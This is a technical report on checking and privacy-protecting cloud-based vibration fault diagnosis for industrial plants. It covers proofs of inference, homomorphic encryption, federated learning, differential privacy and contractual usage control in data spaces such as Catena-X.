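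Real systems add random masks so that the plant learns nothing about the weights. For steps that are not sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, they use a table of allowed inputs and outputs. The vendor usually takes its random numbers from a hash of its own messages, so the plant does not have to answer in each round. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) note in *zkComposer* that this shortcut's security depends on how many successive steps the calculation has.

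### Proving times

A proof is quick to check but slow to make, for two reasons given in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Graphics chips normally run models on 8- or 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The vendor must also commit to every intermediate result, which can take far more memory than the model itself.

The newest proof systems are much faster than earlier ones. Sanjaya and colleagues split a proof into parts that many processor cores can work on at once. This cut the proving time for GPT-2, an early language model, from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds, although producing the answer itself took 0.095 seconds. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) tests a language model with about 250,000 parameters, close to the size of a diagnosis model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives times for an older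 system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion parameters.

| Model | Computer | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, 250,000 parameters | Laptop | 14 s | 0.5 s | *Jolt Atlas* |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 192 processor cores | 9.8 s | 1 ms | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| VGG16, a larger image classifier | 192 processor cores | 20.6 s | 1 ms | Sanjaya and colleagues |
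| GPT-2, 64 words or word parts | 192 processor cores | 30.6 s | 0.3 s | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Graphics chip | 388 s | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

*Bionetta*, which generates proofs on a user's own device, is faster still for very small networks. *Bionetta* (2025) reports that proving a run of LeNet5, a classic digit classifier, takes 3.75 seconds and checking the proof takes 10 ms. An older tool, ezkl, takes 535 seconds to generate a proof for the same network.

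The company Attestable reports a far higher speed of 53 words or word parts a second, with proofs, for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that as of August 12, 2026, the company had not said which proof system it uses, so outsiders could not check whether its proofs are secure. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

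### Are vibration models small enough?

Vibration models are probably small enough to prove one window at a time. Vieira and colleagues used a diagnosis network with about 172,000 parameters, and *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) describes one with fewer than 500,000. Both are about the same size as the model that took 14 seconds on a laptop.

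The number of parameters is only a rough guide, however, because these networks reuse the same weights along the signal. The first layer of the 2026 network has 64 filters, each 100 readings long. If the filters move one reading at a time over a segment of 500 readings, their 6,400 weights are used in about 2.6 million multiplications. A longer window with three axes needs more. None of the proof systems above has a published time for a vibration model, so a vendor would have to measure the time for its own model.

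Proving every window, at 14 seconds each, would keep 82 laptops busy around the clock, because the example sensor fills 5.9 windows a second. Proving 90 randomly chosen windows a day would take one laptop 21 minutes. These proofs give the same 99% chance of detecting a 5% shortfall as repeats do, and nobody outside the vendor needs a copy of the model. The vendor could also prove an alert before the plant stops an expensive machine, because an operator alarm can usually wait 14 seconds.

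A proof is wasted effort if the checker is allowed to hold the model, because running the model again is faster than checking the proof. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a language model took 41 seconds and checking the proof took 0.18 seconds, while running the block again took 0.09 seconds.

Checks that need less computation provide less certainty. In the main method of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the vendor commits to its intermediate results and reveals a few of them. On the seven-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 ms and checking took 12 ms. But the method relies on different models producing recognisably different intermediate results, and the vendor must reveal some of its weights.

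### Choosing a check

| Check | What the plant must trust | Added delay | Cost for one example sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random repeats | Whoever repeats the work, and that the cloud cannot predict the choice | None for the diagnosis; the check comes later | 90 model runs and 1.1 MB a day |
| Planted faults | That the cloud does not recognise the recordings | None | A few minutes of uploads, plus staff time |
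| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker, the measured software and everyone who can open the server | About 0.1 ms per window for a small model | A suitable server, and up to about 20% more computing if well configured |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Seconds or more for each proven window | About 21 laptop-minutes a day for 90 windows |

These methods can also be combined. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes having a trusted execution environment answer immediately, then checking randomly selected answers later with zero-knowledge proofs. For a plant, this would keep alerts fast, and a vendor that had broken into its own server could still be caught. A plant starting today would do best with random repeats, because they need no special hardware and a laboratory can run them with ordinary software.

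None of these checks shows that the model is accurate. The agreed model could still do as badly on new bearings as the one Vieira and colleagues tested. Some proof systems are also meant to prove a model's accuracy on a test set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found that the designers of one such system, zkCNN, never defined what security this proof should provide. Even a sound proof would be weak evidence of accuracy on new bearings if the test set contained bearings from the training data.

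Planted faults test the diagnosis itself, but a plant rarely has enough of them. A model that finds the faults in recordings of ten different failed bearings could still miss one fault in four, since a model that finds 74% of faults would pass this test about 5% of the time. A plant should therefore ask the vendor for results on machines whose data was not used in training before it agrees to put the model's hash in the contract.

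## Can a machine be diagnosed without handing over its raw data?

Random repeats and planted faults can show that a cloud ran the agreed model, but the vendor still has the readings. A trusted execution environment hides the readings from the vendor and adds about 0.1 ms per window, as long as nobody breaks the chip's security. Four other methods don't depend on a chip maker. A plant can send only features or alarms, encrypt its readings so that the cloud calculates on them without seeing them, train a model jointly with other plants while each keeps its own data, or add random noise to whatever it shares.

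### Sending features or alarms

The vendor can never rebuild the exact signal from twenty features per window, but it may still learn sensitive information about the plant from them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Differential Privacy for Industrial Internet of Things* that a factory's peak hours and types of electricity use are enough to infer its production efficiency and what kind of production it runs. One vibration level per window similarly shows machine cycles. A vendor that designed the features could also train a network on its own recordings to convert the features back into approximate readings.

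Coarser features reveal less but also hide faults. *EVAD*, by Falcetta and Roveri, describes an anomaly detector for vibration data that calculates the spectrum of 500 readings per axis, divides it into eight bands and keeps only the average power in each. With the example sensor, each band would be 750 Hz wide, which would hide the shaft speed but also a narrow peak from a damaged bearing. If a fault makes one of the 31 frequencies in a band ten times as strong, the band's average rises by only 29%.

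This may partly explain the detector's uneven results. On three-axis recordings of a motor, it flagged at least 96% of windows when the bearing fault was 0.9 mm deep or more. For faults 0.7 mm deep in the inner ring, it flagged less than 1%, and in one case none.

Without the raw data, the cloud service also can't calculate new features from old readings, so a later model that needs them can't use the old records. A plant can reduce this problem by keeping raw readings on a local disk, which takes about 187 GB per sensor for a month, and uploading the minute around each alarm, which is 4.3 MB.

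The vendor can go further and install its whole model on the edge device, so that only alarms leave the plant. The vendor then learns which machines fail and when, but nothing about production. Faults the model misses produce no alarm, so the vendor never receives the examples it most needs to improve the model. The plant can correct this by sending the readings from before each breakdown.

If the model runs in the plant, both versions are fast enough for operator alarms and keep working when the link is down. If the cloud classifies the features, diagnosis takes about as long as it does with raw windows.

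### Calculating on encrypted readings

Homomorphic encryption lets the plant keep its readings private and the vendor keep its model private. The plant encrypts a window of readings, the cloud runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the plant decrypts the answer. Unless someone breaks the cryptography, the cloud operator learns nothing about the inputs, the answer or any value in between, as Kun (2026) explains in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*. HEIR is Google's software for converting programs, including small trained models, into versions that run on encrypted data.

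Diagnosis uses decimal fractions, so researchers mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which introduces small rounding errors. The example below applies its main ideas to one step from Falcetta and Roveri's detector, measuring how strongly a signal vibrates at one frequency. Suppose a plant has four readings, 3, 1, −1 and 2. The strength at one of the frequencies is (3 − (−1))² + (2 − 1)² = 17.

1. The plant picks a secret key, say 123. It multiplies each reading by 100 so that two decimal places survive, and adds a small random error. The reading 3 becomes 301, and −1 becomes −98.
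2. It hides each of these numbers by adding a random multiple of the key. With the multipliers 57 and 80, it sends the pairs (57, 7312) and (80, 9742), since 57 × 123 + 301 = 7,312 and 80 × 123 − 98 = 9,742.
3. The cloud subtracts the second pair from the first and gets (−23, −2430). The plant could decrypt this as −2,430 + 23 × 123 = 399, or 3.99 after removing the factor of 100. The correct answer is 4.
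4. To square the result, the cloud has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other. A pair (a, b) stands for b − 123a, and its square is b² − 2ab × 123 + a² × 123². The result has three parts instead of two, and reading it takes both the key and its square. The cloud shrinks it back to a pair with a helper key that the plant supplied in advance.
5. The squared value is 159,201, and its scale has grown from 100 to 10,000. The cloud divides by 100 to restore the scale, leaving about 1,592, or 15.92.
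6. The cloud does the same with 2 − 1 and adds the two squares. The plant decrypts the sum and gets about 17.

In the real scheme, the key and the numbers in each pair are long polynomials. With Falcetta and Roveri's settings, one encrypted object holds up to 8,192 readings, and a single operation acts on all of them.

Without the small error, anyone who knew a few readings could solve for the key. For the same reason, the plant should never give the vendor an exact decrypted score. A vendor that learned that (−23, −2430) decrypts to exactly 399 could calculate the key as (399 + 2430) ÷ 23 = 123. The plant should pass on only the label, or add fresh noise to the score first.

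### Why nonlinear steps cost so much

Each multiplication followed by rescaling uses up some of the room that the encrypted numbers started with. Falcetta and Roveri chose settings that allow six such multiplications in a row. A naive version of their first stages would have used five, but they merged several matrices in advance and needed only three, leaving three for the final classifier.

Neural networks also contain steps that additions and multiplications cannot reproduce, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The usual substitute is a polynomial. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best quadratic is 0.5x + 0.5x² + 0.0625, which is never off by more than 0.0625. Outside that range the error grows quickly, and at −3 the quadratic gives 3.06 instead of 0.

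This is a particular danger in machine diagnosis because a failing machine tends to produce larger readings than those used to choose the range. Widening the range makes the approximation less accurate everywhere, and a more accurate polynomial needs more multiplications. A polynomial of degree 15 needs at least four multiplications in a row.

When the encrypted numbers have no room left for further calculation, the cloud can refresh them with a procedure called bootstrapping, which has traditionally been the slowest part. Falcetta and Roveri avoided both problems by using a classifier that needs only additions and multiplications and by leaving out the square root that normally ends a spectrum calculation.

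### Bearings diagnosed under encryption

Encryption didn't change Falcetta and Roveri's detection rates for any type or depth of fault, so the missed 0.7 mm faults are a weakness of the model. The model also flagged 5% to 6% of healthy windows. At one window an hour, that would mean more than one false alarm a day per sensor, so a plant should wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

Their detection rates may also overstate how well the method works, because the detector learns only from healthy readings, which came from a single set-up in each dataset.

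On a workstation with two server processors, the calculation took 8 seconds per three-axis sample and 12 seconds per Case Western sample. An encrypted three-axis sample took up 17 MB, while the same 500 readings per axis from the example sensor take 3,000 bytes unencrypted. The plant also had to send 349 MB of helper keys once. Falcetta and Roveri assumed a 1 Gbit/s connection, which would send 17 MB in 0.14 seconds. The 10 Mbit/s line from the latency budget would take 13.6 seconds, longer than the 8-second calculation.

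Sending one sample an hour from the example sensor would use 408 MB of traffic and about three minutes of computing a day, which is reasonable for planning maintenance. Sending all its readings this way would produce 408 MB every second and need about 190 such workstations running continuously.

El-Hajj, El Attar and colleagues (2025) reached 97.92% accuracy on the Case Western recordings with a delay of 1,100 ms in *Securing Fault Diagnosis in IoT-Enabled Industrial Systems Using Homomorphic Encryption*. They judge the delay acceptable for uses that are not real-time. An operator alarm with minutes to spare could also tolerate it, since the example sensor's total delay would rise from about 0.2 to 1.3 seconds.

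Throughput is a bigger problem. If the 1,100 ms is the computing time for one window, keeping up with the example sensor's 506,250 windows a day would take seven such computers. At 97.92% accuracy, the model would also give about 10,500 wrong answers a day, even if it did as well on a real machine as on bearings it may have trained on.

The other bearing study of that year, *Homomorphic encryption-based fault diagnosis in IoT-enabled industrial systems* by Byun, Kim and Son (2025), has a better test. They trained a network on the Case Western data and validated it on a private dataset, where it scored 95.92%, which they describe as comparable to the best models that work on unencrypted data. They replaced the nonlinear steps with polynomials chosen to minimize the largest error. Using the spectrum instead of the raw signal cut the computing time almost threefold.

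### Faster hardware

The amount by which encryption slows a model varies widely. Falcetta and Roveri cite a slowdown of 50 to 100 times as typical, while *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) measured about 1,000 times, with similar accuracy. At 1,000 times, a 5 ms model run would take 5 seconds.

Specialized hardware is quickly closing the gap. *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted CKKS to Huawei's Ascend chips, which data centers already use for AI. One chip classified an encrypted image with ResNet-20, a small image network, in 9.87 seconds, compared with 810.70 seconds on an ordinary processor. ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 parameters, somewhat more than the diagnosis network of about 172,000 that Vieira and colleagues used. On a simpler task, recognising handwritten digits, the chip averaged 20 ms per image,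 but only by processing many images together. A plant could do the same with windows from many sensors if it can wait for all of them to arrive.

Bootstrapping took 0.95 seconds in Ke and colleagues' work. *WHET* (2026), a design for a dedicated chip, reduces this to 0.915 ms, and *TUTTI* (2026) reports under 3 ms on an ordinary processor. These times may cover different amounts of data, so they are better evidence that bootstrapping is getting faster than of how much faster one system is than another.

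Intel's Heracles chip ran seven basic encrypted operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a server processor, according to Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026). But ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes it as a proof of concept rather than a product ready for use. *Niobium opens developer partner programme for The Fog* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the company Niobium opened a cloud service with dedicated hardware to early partners in June 2026, so plants can already rent something similar on a small scale.

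On November 30, 2026, the company Belfort released a preview of a language model with eight billion parameters that works entirely on encrypted text. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports that the model produces two words or word parts a second. A vibration model is tens of thousands of times smaller, so diagnosing one window of vibration data a minute under encryption now looks like an engineering problem. That would be fast enough for most operator alarms, but someone still has to build such a service and time it.

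In *Potential of Homomorphic Encryption for Cloud Computing Use Cases in Manufacturing*, Kiesel, Lakatsch and colleagues (2023) chose predictive maintenance as one of two promising uses because secrecy can matter more there than speed. They describe the choice as a trade-off between security, time and cost.

### What encryption takes away from the vendor

When the vendor cannot read the diagnosis, it cannot call the technician about a fault, so the plant has to decrypt each result and raise the alert itself. If the plant's edge device fails, no alerts go out. The vendor also can't see which faults its model misses, and it gains no fault examples from its customers.

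Training is possible under encryption, but slow. Falcetta and Roveri's system needs its training data unencrypted. In *Secure Transfer Learning for Machine Fault Diagnosis under Different Operating Conditions*, Jin, Ragab and Aung train only the final classifier under encryption. The vendor keeps this classifier and gives its customers the part of the network that extracts features. The plant calculates the features, encrypts them and sends them to the vendor, which adjusts the classifier to that plant's operating conditions without seeing the unencrypted features. This raised accuracy by up to 20% and took about 3.85 hours on an ordinary server.

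The cloud holds the plant's public key, so a dishonest cloud can encrypt a "normal" diagnosis and return it without running the model. Planted faults work especially well against this, because a cloud that sees only encrypted windows cannot tell which ones were planted.

Even an honest cloud can return wrong results. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that a single flipped bit in the hardware can ruin a decrypted result, and that the server cannot detect it. Running the calculation twice would usually expose the error, but would double the computation.

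### Splitting the work among several servers

In secure multi-party computation, several servers calculate a result together without any of them having access to the data. Suppose the plant splits the reading 5 into 17 and −12 and sends one part to each of two servers. Each server multiplies its part by a model weight of 3, and they return 51 and −36. The plant adds these and gets 15. In practice the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so one part alone reveals nothing about the reading.

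Additions and multiplications by known weights take almost no time. If the vendor's weights must also stay secret, the servers have to exchange messages for each layer of multiplications, as they do for nonlinear steps, and the distance between them matters more than their computing power. With a round trip of 75 ms between London and New York, 20 exchanges take 1.5 seconds. Two servers in the same city would take much less time.

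The method fails if the servers pool their parts. Bachlechner and colleagues stress that no guarantee remains once too many servers collude, and that protocols become slower when they must also withstand servers that break the rules. Chen, Lu and Zhang (2017) also assume no collusion in *An Efficient Fog-Assisted Unstable Sensor Detection Scheme with Privacy Preserved*, which describes a way to find noisy sensors. One device near the sensors combines their encrypted readings, and a second decrypts only the combined value and calculates how widely the readings scatter. If the first device passed along the individual readings, the second could decrypt them all.

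A plant could choose two competing cloud providers and forbid them to cooperate, but it could not check whether they comply. For a small model, the method can be fast enough for operator alarms if the servers are close together.

### Training together while each plant keeps its readings

Federated learning addresses the shortage of fault examples. Jin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that simple classifiers need at least 10 × k ÷ p training examples, where k is the number of features and p is the share of the rarer class. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Class-imbalance privacy-preserving federated learning for decentralized fault diagnosis with biometric authentication*, quote a survey by the bearing maker SKF that puts the ratio of faulty to normal at about 1 to 180. At that ratio, a classifier with 20 features would need about 36,000 examples, 200 of them faulty, and few plants see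 200 bearing failures.

In each round, a server sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the new weights, and the server averages them. With M sites, the averaging step that Lu and colleagues use for each weight w is

w_new = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M) ÷ M

If three plants return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a weight, the new weight is their simple average, 0.5. Many systems instead count each plant in proportion to its data. If the plants trained on 1,000, 1,000 and 8,000 windows, the result is 0.71, and the plant with the most data largely determines the model.

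An update of 172,000 weights at four bytes each takes 688 kB, so a plant sends and receives 138 MB in total over a hundred training rounds, about as much data as the example sensor produces in half an hour. The finished model runs on the edge device, so training speed has no effect on alarms, and diagnosis can meet an operator's deadline and continue without a network link.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on data from real wind turbines and report that it handled the shortage of fault examples better than five other methods. This comparison does not by itself show what a plant loses by not pooling its data. To measure that loss, a vendor should train the same network once on one plant's data, once on all the plants' pooled data and once by federated learning, then test all three versions on machines that no site trained on. The vendor should also state the number of sites, because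 a result from three sites is weak evidence of how the method would perform across three hundred.

### Why differing machines hurt

Suppose a model consists of a single alarm threshold. At plant A, healthy pumps vibrate at level 2 and faulty ones at 4, so local training gives a threshold of 3. Plant B has bigger pumps, which vibrate at 6 when healthy and 10 when faulty, so local training gives 8. Averaging the two thresholds gives 5.5, which misses every fault at plant A and raises an alarm on every healthy pump at plant B.

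Pooling the data wouldn't fix this model either, because no single threshold separates 2 and 6 from 4 and 10. The threshold has to depend on the type of pump. Plants could share most of the network and each adjust the last layer to their own machines, as Jin and colleagues do with their classifier. A machine builder could also average only over customers with the same model of pump.

Averaging larger networks brings another difficulty. In one plant's network, the first filter may have learned to recognise inner-ring faults and the second outer-ring faults, while in another plant's network the order is reversed. Averaging these networks produces two filters that recognise neither fault. Sending every plant the same model at the start of each round limits this problem, but the longer the plants train between rounds, the more their networks differ.

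Faults are rare, which adds to the problem because sites that have never had one keep pulling the average towards "normal". In Lu and colleagues' method, the server uses changes in the network's last layer to estimate how often each fault occurs across all sites, then gives mistakes on rare faults more weight in the next round.

### What a model update gives away

The readings stay in the plant, but the updates sent out can reveal them. Suppose a model multiplies two readings by two weights and adds a constant. If the readings are 3 and 5 and the output is too high by 2, standard training calculates corrections in proportion to 2 × 3 = 6 for the first weight, 2 × 5 = 10 for the second, and 2 for the constant. Anyone who sees these corrections can divide the first two by the third to recover the readings, 3 and 5.

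The server can calculate the corrections because it has both the model it sent out and the one that came back. An update based on thousands of windows gives only a blend of them, though a blended spectrum may still show a machine's usual speed. The server could also estimate how many faults a single plant has had, using the kind of estimate that Lu and colleagues make for the whole group.

Lu and colleagues try to prevent this by having each site add random noise to its weights and by uploading only a random selection of the sites' updates. They also use face recognition to check who authorises a site's connection to the server. The face check keeps out unauthorised people but hides nothing from the server.

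Secure aggregation gives the server only the total of the plants' updates. Suppose plants A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on the secret number 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 11. In each pair, the first plant adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it.

- A sends 3 + 20 + 7 = 30.
- B sends 5 − 20 + 11 = −4.
- C sends 4 − 7 − 11 = −14.

The server adds these to get 12 and divides by three, without seeing any of the original updates. If C's connection fails halfway through, the numbers no longer cancel, so practical systems need a way to recover. With only two plants, each could subtract its own update from the total and learn the other's. The server could also learn a plant's update by inventing all the other participants, so the plants should check who else is in the group.

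The sites can also encrypt their updates homomorphically, so that the server can add them up without decrypting them, as *Privacy-Preserving Vehicle Intrusion Detection System* describes for cars. This addition takes far less computation than running a whole diagnosis on encrypted data. But if all sites share one decryption key, a single site that colludes with the server can expose everyone's updates.

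### Poisoned updates from a competitor

Bachlechner and colleagues warn that competitors may have a reason to cause each other more downtime by contributing malicious data. Federated learning makes this easier because an attacker can write the model update directly instead of tampering with data.

Suppose ten plants share the alarm threshold from the earlier example, and nine of them send the honest value 3. The tenth, a competitor that wants the threshold at 5 so that faults at level 4 go unnoticed, sends 23. The average is then (27 + 23) ÷ 10 = 5. The server can prevent this by limiting each value to within 1 of the median. The attacker can then send 4 at most, and the threshold rises only to 3.1.

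This defence also trims the update of an honest plant that has just seen a new kind of fault, because that update differs from all the others. Secure aggregation conflicts with the defence, since a server that receives only totals cannot spot the value 23. A compromise is to add up the updates in small groups of sites and compare the group totals, which hides each site within its group but exposes more than one grand total would.

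Bachlechner and colleagues would like proof that all the training data came from genuine sensors. This would stop invented readings, but not a plant labelling genuine readings of a failing bearing as healthy.

### Differential privacy

Noise on an update is only as good as the promise it can keep. Differential privacy makes the promise exact. It compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A method M, which includes some randomness, is ε-differentially private if for every set S of possible results

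P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it, so an observer learns little about whether the record was included. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. To publish a number with this protection, the plant calculates the most that one record could change it, divides by ε, and adds random noise of about that size. The protection holds even against an observer who knows all the other records.

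A customer list is already divided into records, but a vibration signal is continuous, so the plant has to decide what counts as a record. Suppose it wants to publish a machine's average vibration level for the day, on a scale from 0 to 10 mm/s.

| One record | Most it can change the daily average | Typical noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One window (0.17 seconds) | 0.00002 mm/s | 0.00002 mm/s |
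| One machining cycle (50 seconds) | 0.006 mm/s | 0.006 mm/s |
| One hour | 0.42 mm/s | 0.42 mm/s |
| The whole day | 10 mm/s | 10 mm/s |

Protecting a single window of data leaves the reported number almost as useful, but hides nothing that a competitor would want to know. Protecting an hour still lets the vendor see a pump's vibration rise from 2 to 4 mm/s over several weeks. Protecting the whole day makes the number useless.

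Publishing more often weakens the protection. Suppose the plant sends a level for every window, with noise of about 10 mm/s on each. The noise hides a rise of 4 mm/s in any single window. But a cut that lasts 40 seconds covers 234 windows, and averaging them reduces the noise to about 0.9 mm/s, so the rise stands out. Averaging also shows the vendor slow wear in the bearing, because the noise affects both signals in the same way.

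For the same reason, differential privacy is a poor fit for diagnosing one machine. An answer that hardly depends on any one machine's data cannot show that this machine is about to fail. Differential privacy suits questions about a fleet, such as the average level of a thousand pumps. Noise of only 0.01 mm/s is enough to hide any one pump's whole day of data in that average, because each pump contributes a thousandth of the result.

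Adding noise can also protect joint training. The server limits the total size of each plant's update, then adds noise to every weight in the average. If the noise on each weight is the size limit divided by the number of plants, the noise over 172,000 weights has a total size 415 times that amount. This is 41 times the largest allowed update with ten plants, and 0.4 times with a thousand. The noise does less harm than these ratios suggest because it points in random directions, but ten plants would probably still learn very little from each other, and each further round of training weakens the privacy protection.

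Lu and colleagues report that their noisy version, with noise scaled to the weights, kept its high accuracy on the wind turbines. A formal privacy guarantee also needs a limit on what each site can contribute, so this result doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost at a given ε.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for rare faults. If only one plant in the group has had a cracked bearing cage, protecting whole plants means the model must be nearly the same as it would be without that plant's data. The other plants then can't learn to recognise the fault, even though that was why they joined. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues described differential privacy in industry as still in its infancy.

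Privacy also depends on who adds the noise. If a trusted server adds it to the average, the other plants and anyone with the finished model cannot tell what one plant contributed, but the server can. If each plant adds its own noise before uploading, the server cannot tell either, but the model loses more accuracy. Adding the noise takes no noticeable time, so a model trained this way can still run in the plant and raise alarms. Noisy fleet statistics are useful only for maintenance planning.

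### Combining the methods

For most pumps and fans, a plant can run the model on its edge device, upload alarms and coarse features, and release a minute of raw readings when the vendor needs it. Joining a federated group is worthwhile if the other members have similar machines. Encrypted diagnosis makes most sense for the few sensors that record how the plant makes its products, if the vendor refuses to install its model on site and one diagnosis every few minutes is enough.

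| Method | Who cannot see what | What it costs | Fast enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features or alarms only | The vendor cannot see the raw signal, but features still show machine cycles and alarms show failures | Weak faults may disappear, and nobody can re-analyse old data | Operator alarms, even without a link if the model runs in the plant |
| Homomorphic encryption | The cloud and vendor cannot see the readings or the answer | In bearing tests, 1 to 12 seconds per diagnosis, and 11 to 17 MB per encrypted sample in one of them | Maintenance planning, and operator alarms if a few windows are enough |
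| Federated learning | The vendor and other plants cannot see the readings; with secure aggregation, they cannot see single updates either | About 1.4 MB per training round, lower accuracy if machines differ, and a risk of poisoning | Operator alarms, since the model runs in the plant |
| Differential privacy | Whoever receives the result cannot tell whether one record was in the data | Noise that hides rare faults and is large for small groups | Maintenance planning for fleets; operator alarms if used only in training |

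## Who may use the data afterwards, and how is that enforced?

Even a plant that keeps its raw readings on the edge device has to release some of them, for example when a vendor investigating an alarm needs the minute of readings around it. The plant can check the vendor's login and encrypt the transfer. But the vendor has to decrypt the readings to study them, and no login or key at the plant controls the decrypted copy. The vendor can forward it, keep it for ten years or use it to train a model for the plant's competitors.

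Access control determines who may open a file. Usage control adds rules for what happens next, such as what the recipient may use the data for, how long they may use it, when they must delete it, and whether they may use it to train models for other customers.

### What software can enforce

The International Data Spaces Association, which develops standards for sharing data between companies, publishes templates for such rules. One limits use to a purpose such as research, and another requires the data to be deleted after use. The rules are written in ODRL, a machine-readable language, so that software can act on them.

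The International Data Spaces Association's *IDS Policy Enforcement* describes how to enforce rules on data use after sharing. Control points in the recipient's software intercept each flow of data and query a decision engine, which allows the flow, blocks it or changes the data first. If a diagnosis program requests a window of data on day 31 of a 30-day permission, the engine blocks the request. It could also replace a raw window with features before passing the data on.

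Such software can count days and identify programs, but it cannot detect why someone opens a file. Reading a window of data to diagnose a bearing looks the same as reading it to train a model. The plant can get around this by replacing the rule about purpose with one that names the only program allowed to read the data.

The recipient still runs the computer and could alter the control points. To prevent that, the control points would have to run in a trusted execution environment, and the plant would have to release its key only after attestation. Even then, an approved program could write the readings to a second file if nobody had examined its code.

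### One rule in Catena-X

Catena-X is a data space for the car industry, meaning a network in which companies keep data on their own systems and exchange it directly under common rules. Each member has a connector, a program that publishes offers, negotiates agreements and starts transfers. For example, a gearbox parts plant might want to give a vendor its vibration readings under the rule "use for bearing diagnosis, delete after 30 days".

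1. The plant writes an offer consisting of a dataset, an access policy that determines who can see the offer, and a usage policy that contains the terms. Under Catena-X's *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange v1.0.0*, the usage policy must name the common framework agreement and a purpose. If none of the predefined purposes fits bearing diagnosis, the plant can write its own. It then adds the 30-day limit and a deletion clause.
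2. The plant's connector shows the offer only to the vendor, which it recognises by a business partner number and a digital membership credential.
3. When the vendor's connector asks for an agreement, the plant's connector checks a second credential, which proves that the vendor has accepted the framework. It does not check the purpose. According to Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies in Catena-X*, from the open-source project that develops the connector software, the vendor only has to consent to it.
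4. The two connectors conclude the agreement. In the underlying software, as Eclipse EDC explains, this is a record that contains the usage policy and works as a token for access, tied to the vendor's identity.
5. The vendor's connector fetches the readings.

None of these steps forces anyone to delete a file on day 30. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies And Contract Definition* states that software does not currently enforce usage policies, which depend on legal agreements.

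| Part of the rule | Where the plant states it | What the software checks | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this vendor | Access policy | The vendor's number and credential | Who concluded the agreement |
| For bearing diagnosis | Purpose in the usage policy | That the vendor accepted it | The agreed purpose, but not the actual use |
| For 30 days | A number in the usage policy | That the entry has the right format | The start and length of the permission |
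| Then delete | Deletion clause | That the entry has the right format | The duty to delete, but not the deletion |

In the standard clauses published by Catena-X, the 30 days start when the companies conclude the agreement, but the plant probably meant them to start when each window of readings arrives. If the plant streams readings under one agreement, the vendor has to delete a window that arrives on day 29 after only one day, and then needs a new agreement. To give every window about 30 days, the plant could conclude a separate agreement for each day's data, or refer to a separate contract with its own deletion rule.

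At the end of the period, the vendor must delete the data from all systems, and from backups where it can do so with reasonable effort. It must confirm the deletion in writing if the plant asks. It may keep a copy for as long as it needs one to protect its legitimate interests against the plant, for instance to show that the plant broke the contract. It may also keep using the same readings if it received them under another valid contract.

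Catena-X's framework, *Data Exchange Governance* (2025), lets the vendor pass the data to its affiliated companies when the purpose requires it, unless the parties agree otherwise. A plant that supplies competitors of the vendor's parent company should therefore add a clause forbidding this. German law applies, and by default disputes go to the court where the data provider is based. The plant, as data provider, can therefore sue at home, but it still needs evidence.

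### Can a plant prove misuse?

Access logs are the usual evidence of how a vendor has used a plant's data. A log can show that an employee opened the plant's files at night, and it can settle a dispute between two honest companies. But the vendor writes the log, and someone who copies the files from a backup may leave no entry in it. If the vendor sends the plant a root hash of the log each day, as companies can do with shared records, it cannot change old entries unnoticed, though it can still omit new ones before sending that day's hash.

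The plant gets a better log if it holds the keys. It can encrypt each day's readings with a separate key, which the vendor's program has to fetch from a key service that the plant controls and that records every request. On day 31 the plant destroys the key, which makes all encrypted copies unreadable, including those in backups the vendor could not reasonably reach. This enforces deletion without the vendor's help, unless the vendor has saved the key or a decrypted copy. A 30-day store needs only 30 keys of 32 bytes per sensor. Before destroying a key, the plant should make sure it has its own copy of anything an insurer might ask for.

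A watermark can show whose copy leaked. Suppose the plant sends the same readings to a machine builder and a maintenance firm. Before sending them, the edge device raises or lowers each reading by one unit, following a different secret random pattern for each recipient. If readings later turn up at a competitor, the plant subtracts its originals to recover the pattern in the leaked copy. Forty readings are enough to tell the two patterns apart, since the chance that the wrong one matches all of them is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

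Without the original readings, the plant has to detect the pattern within the vibration data. If the readings typically vary by 1,000 units, detecting a change of one unit with a margin of five standard deviations takes about 25 million readings, or 12 minutes of data from all three axes.

Rounding the readings to 12 bits removes most of the watermark, and features computed from the data or models trained on it don't carry the watermark at all. Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the patterns differ. Since the plant knows both patterns, an accused company can also argue that the plant leaked the marked copy. Because each copy differs from the original, the edge device has to sign each one separately.

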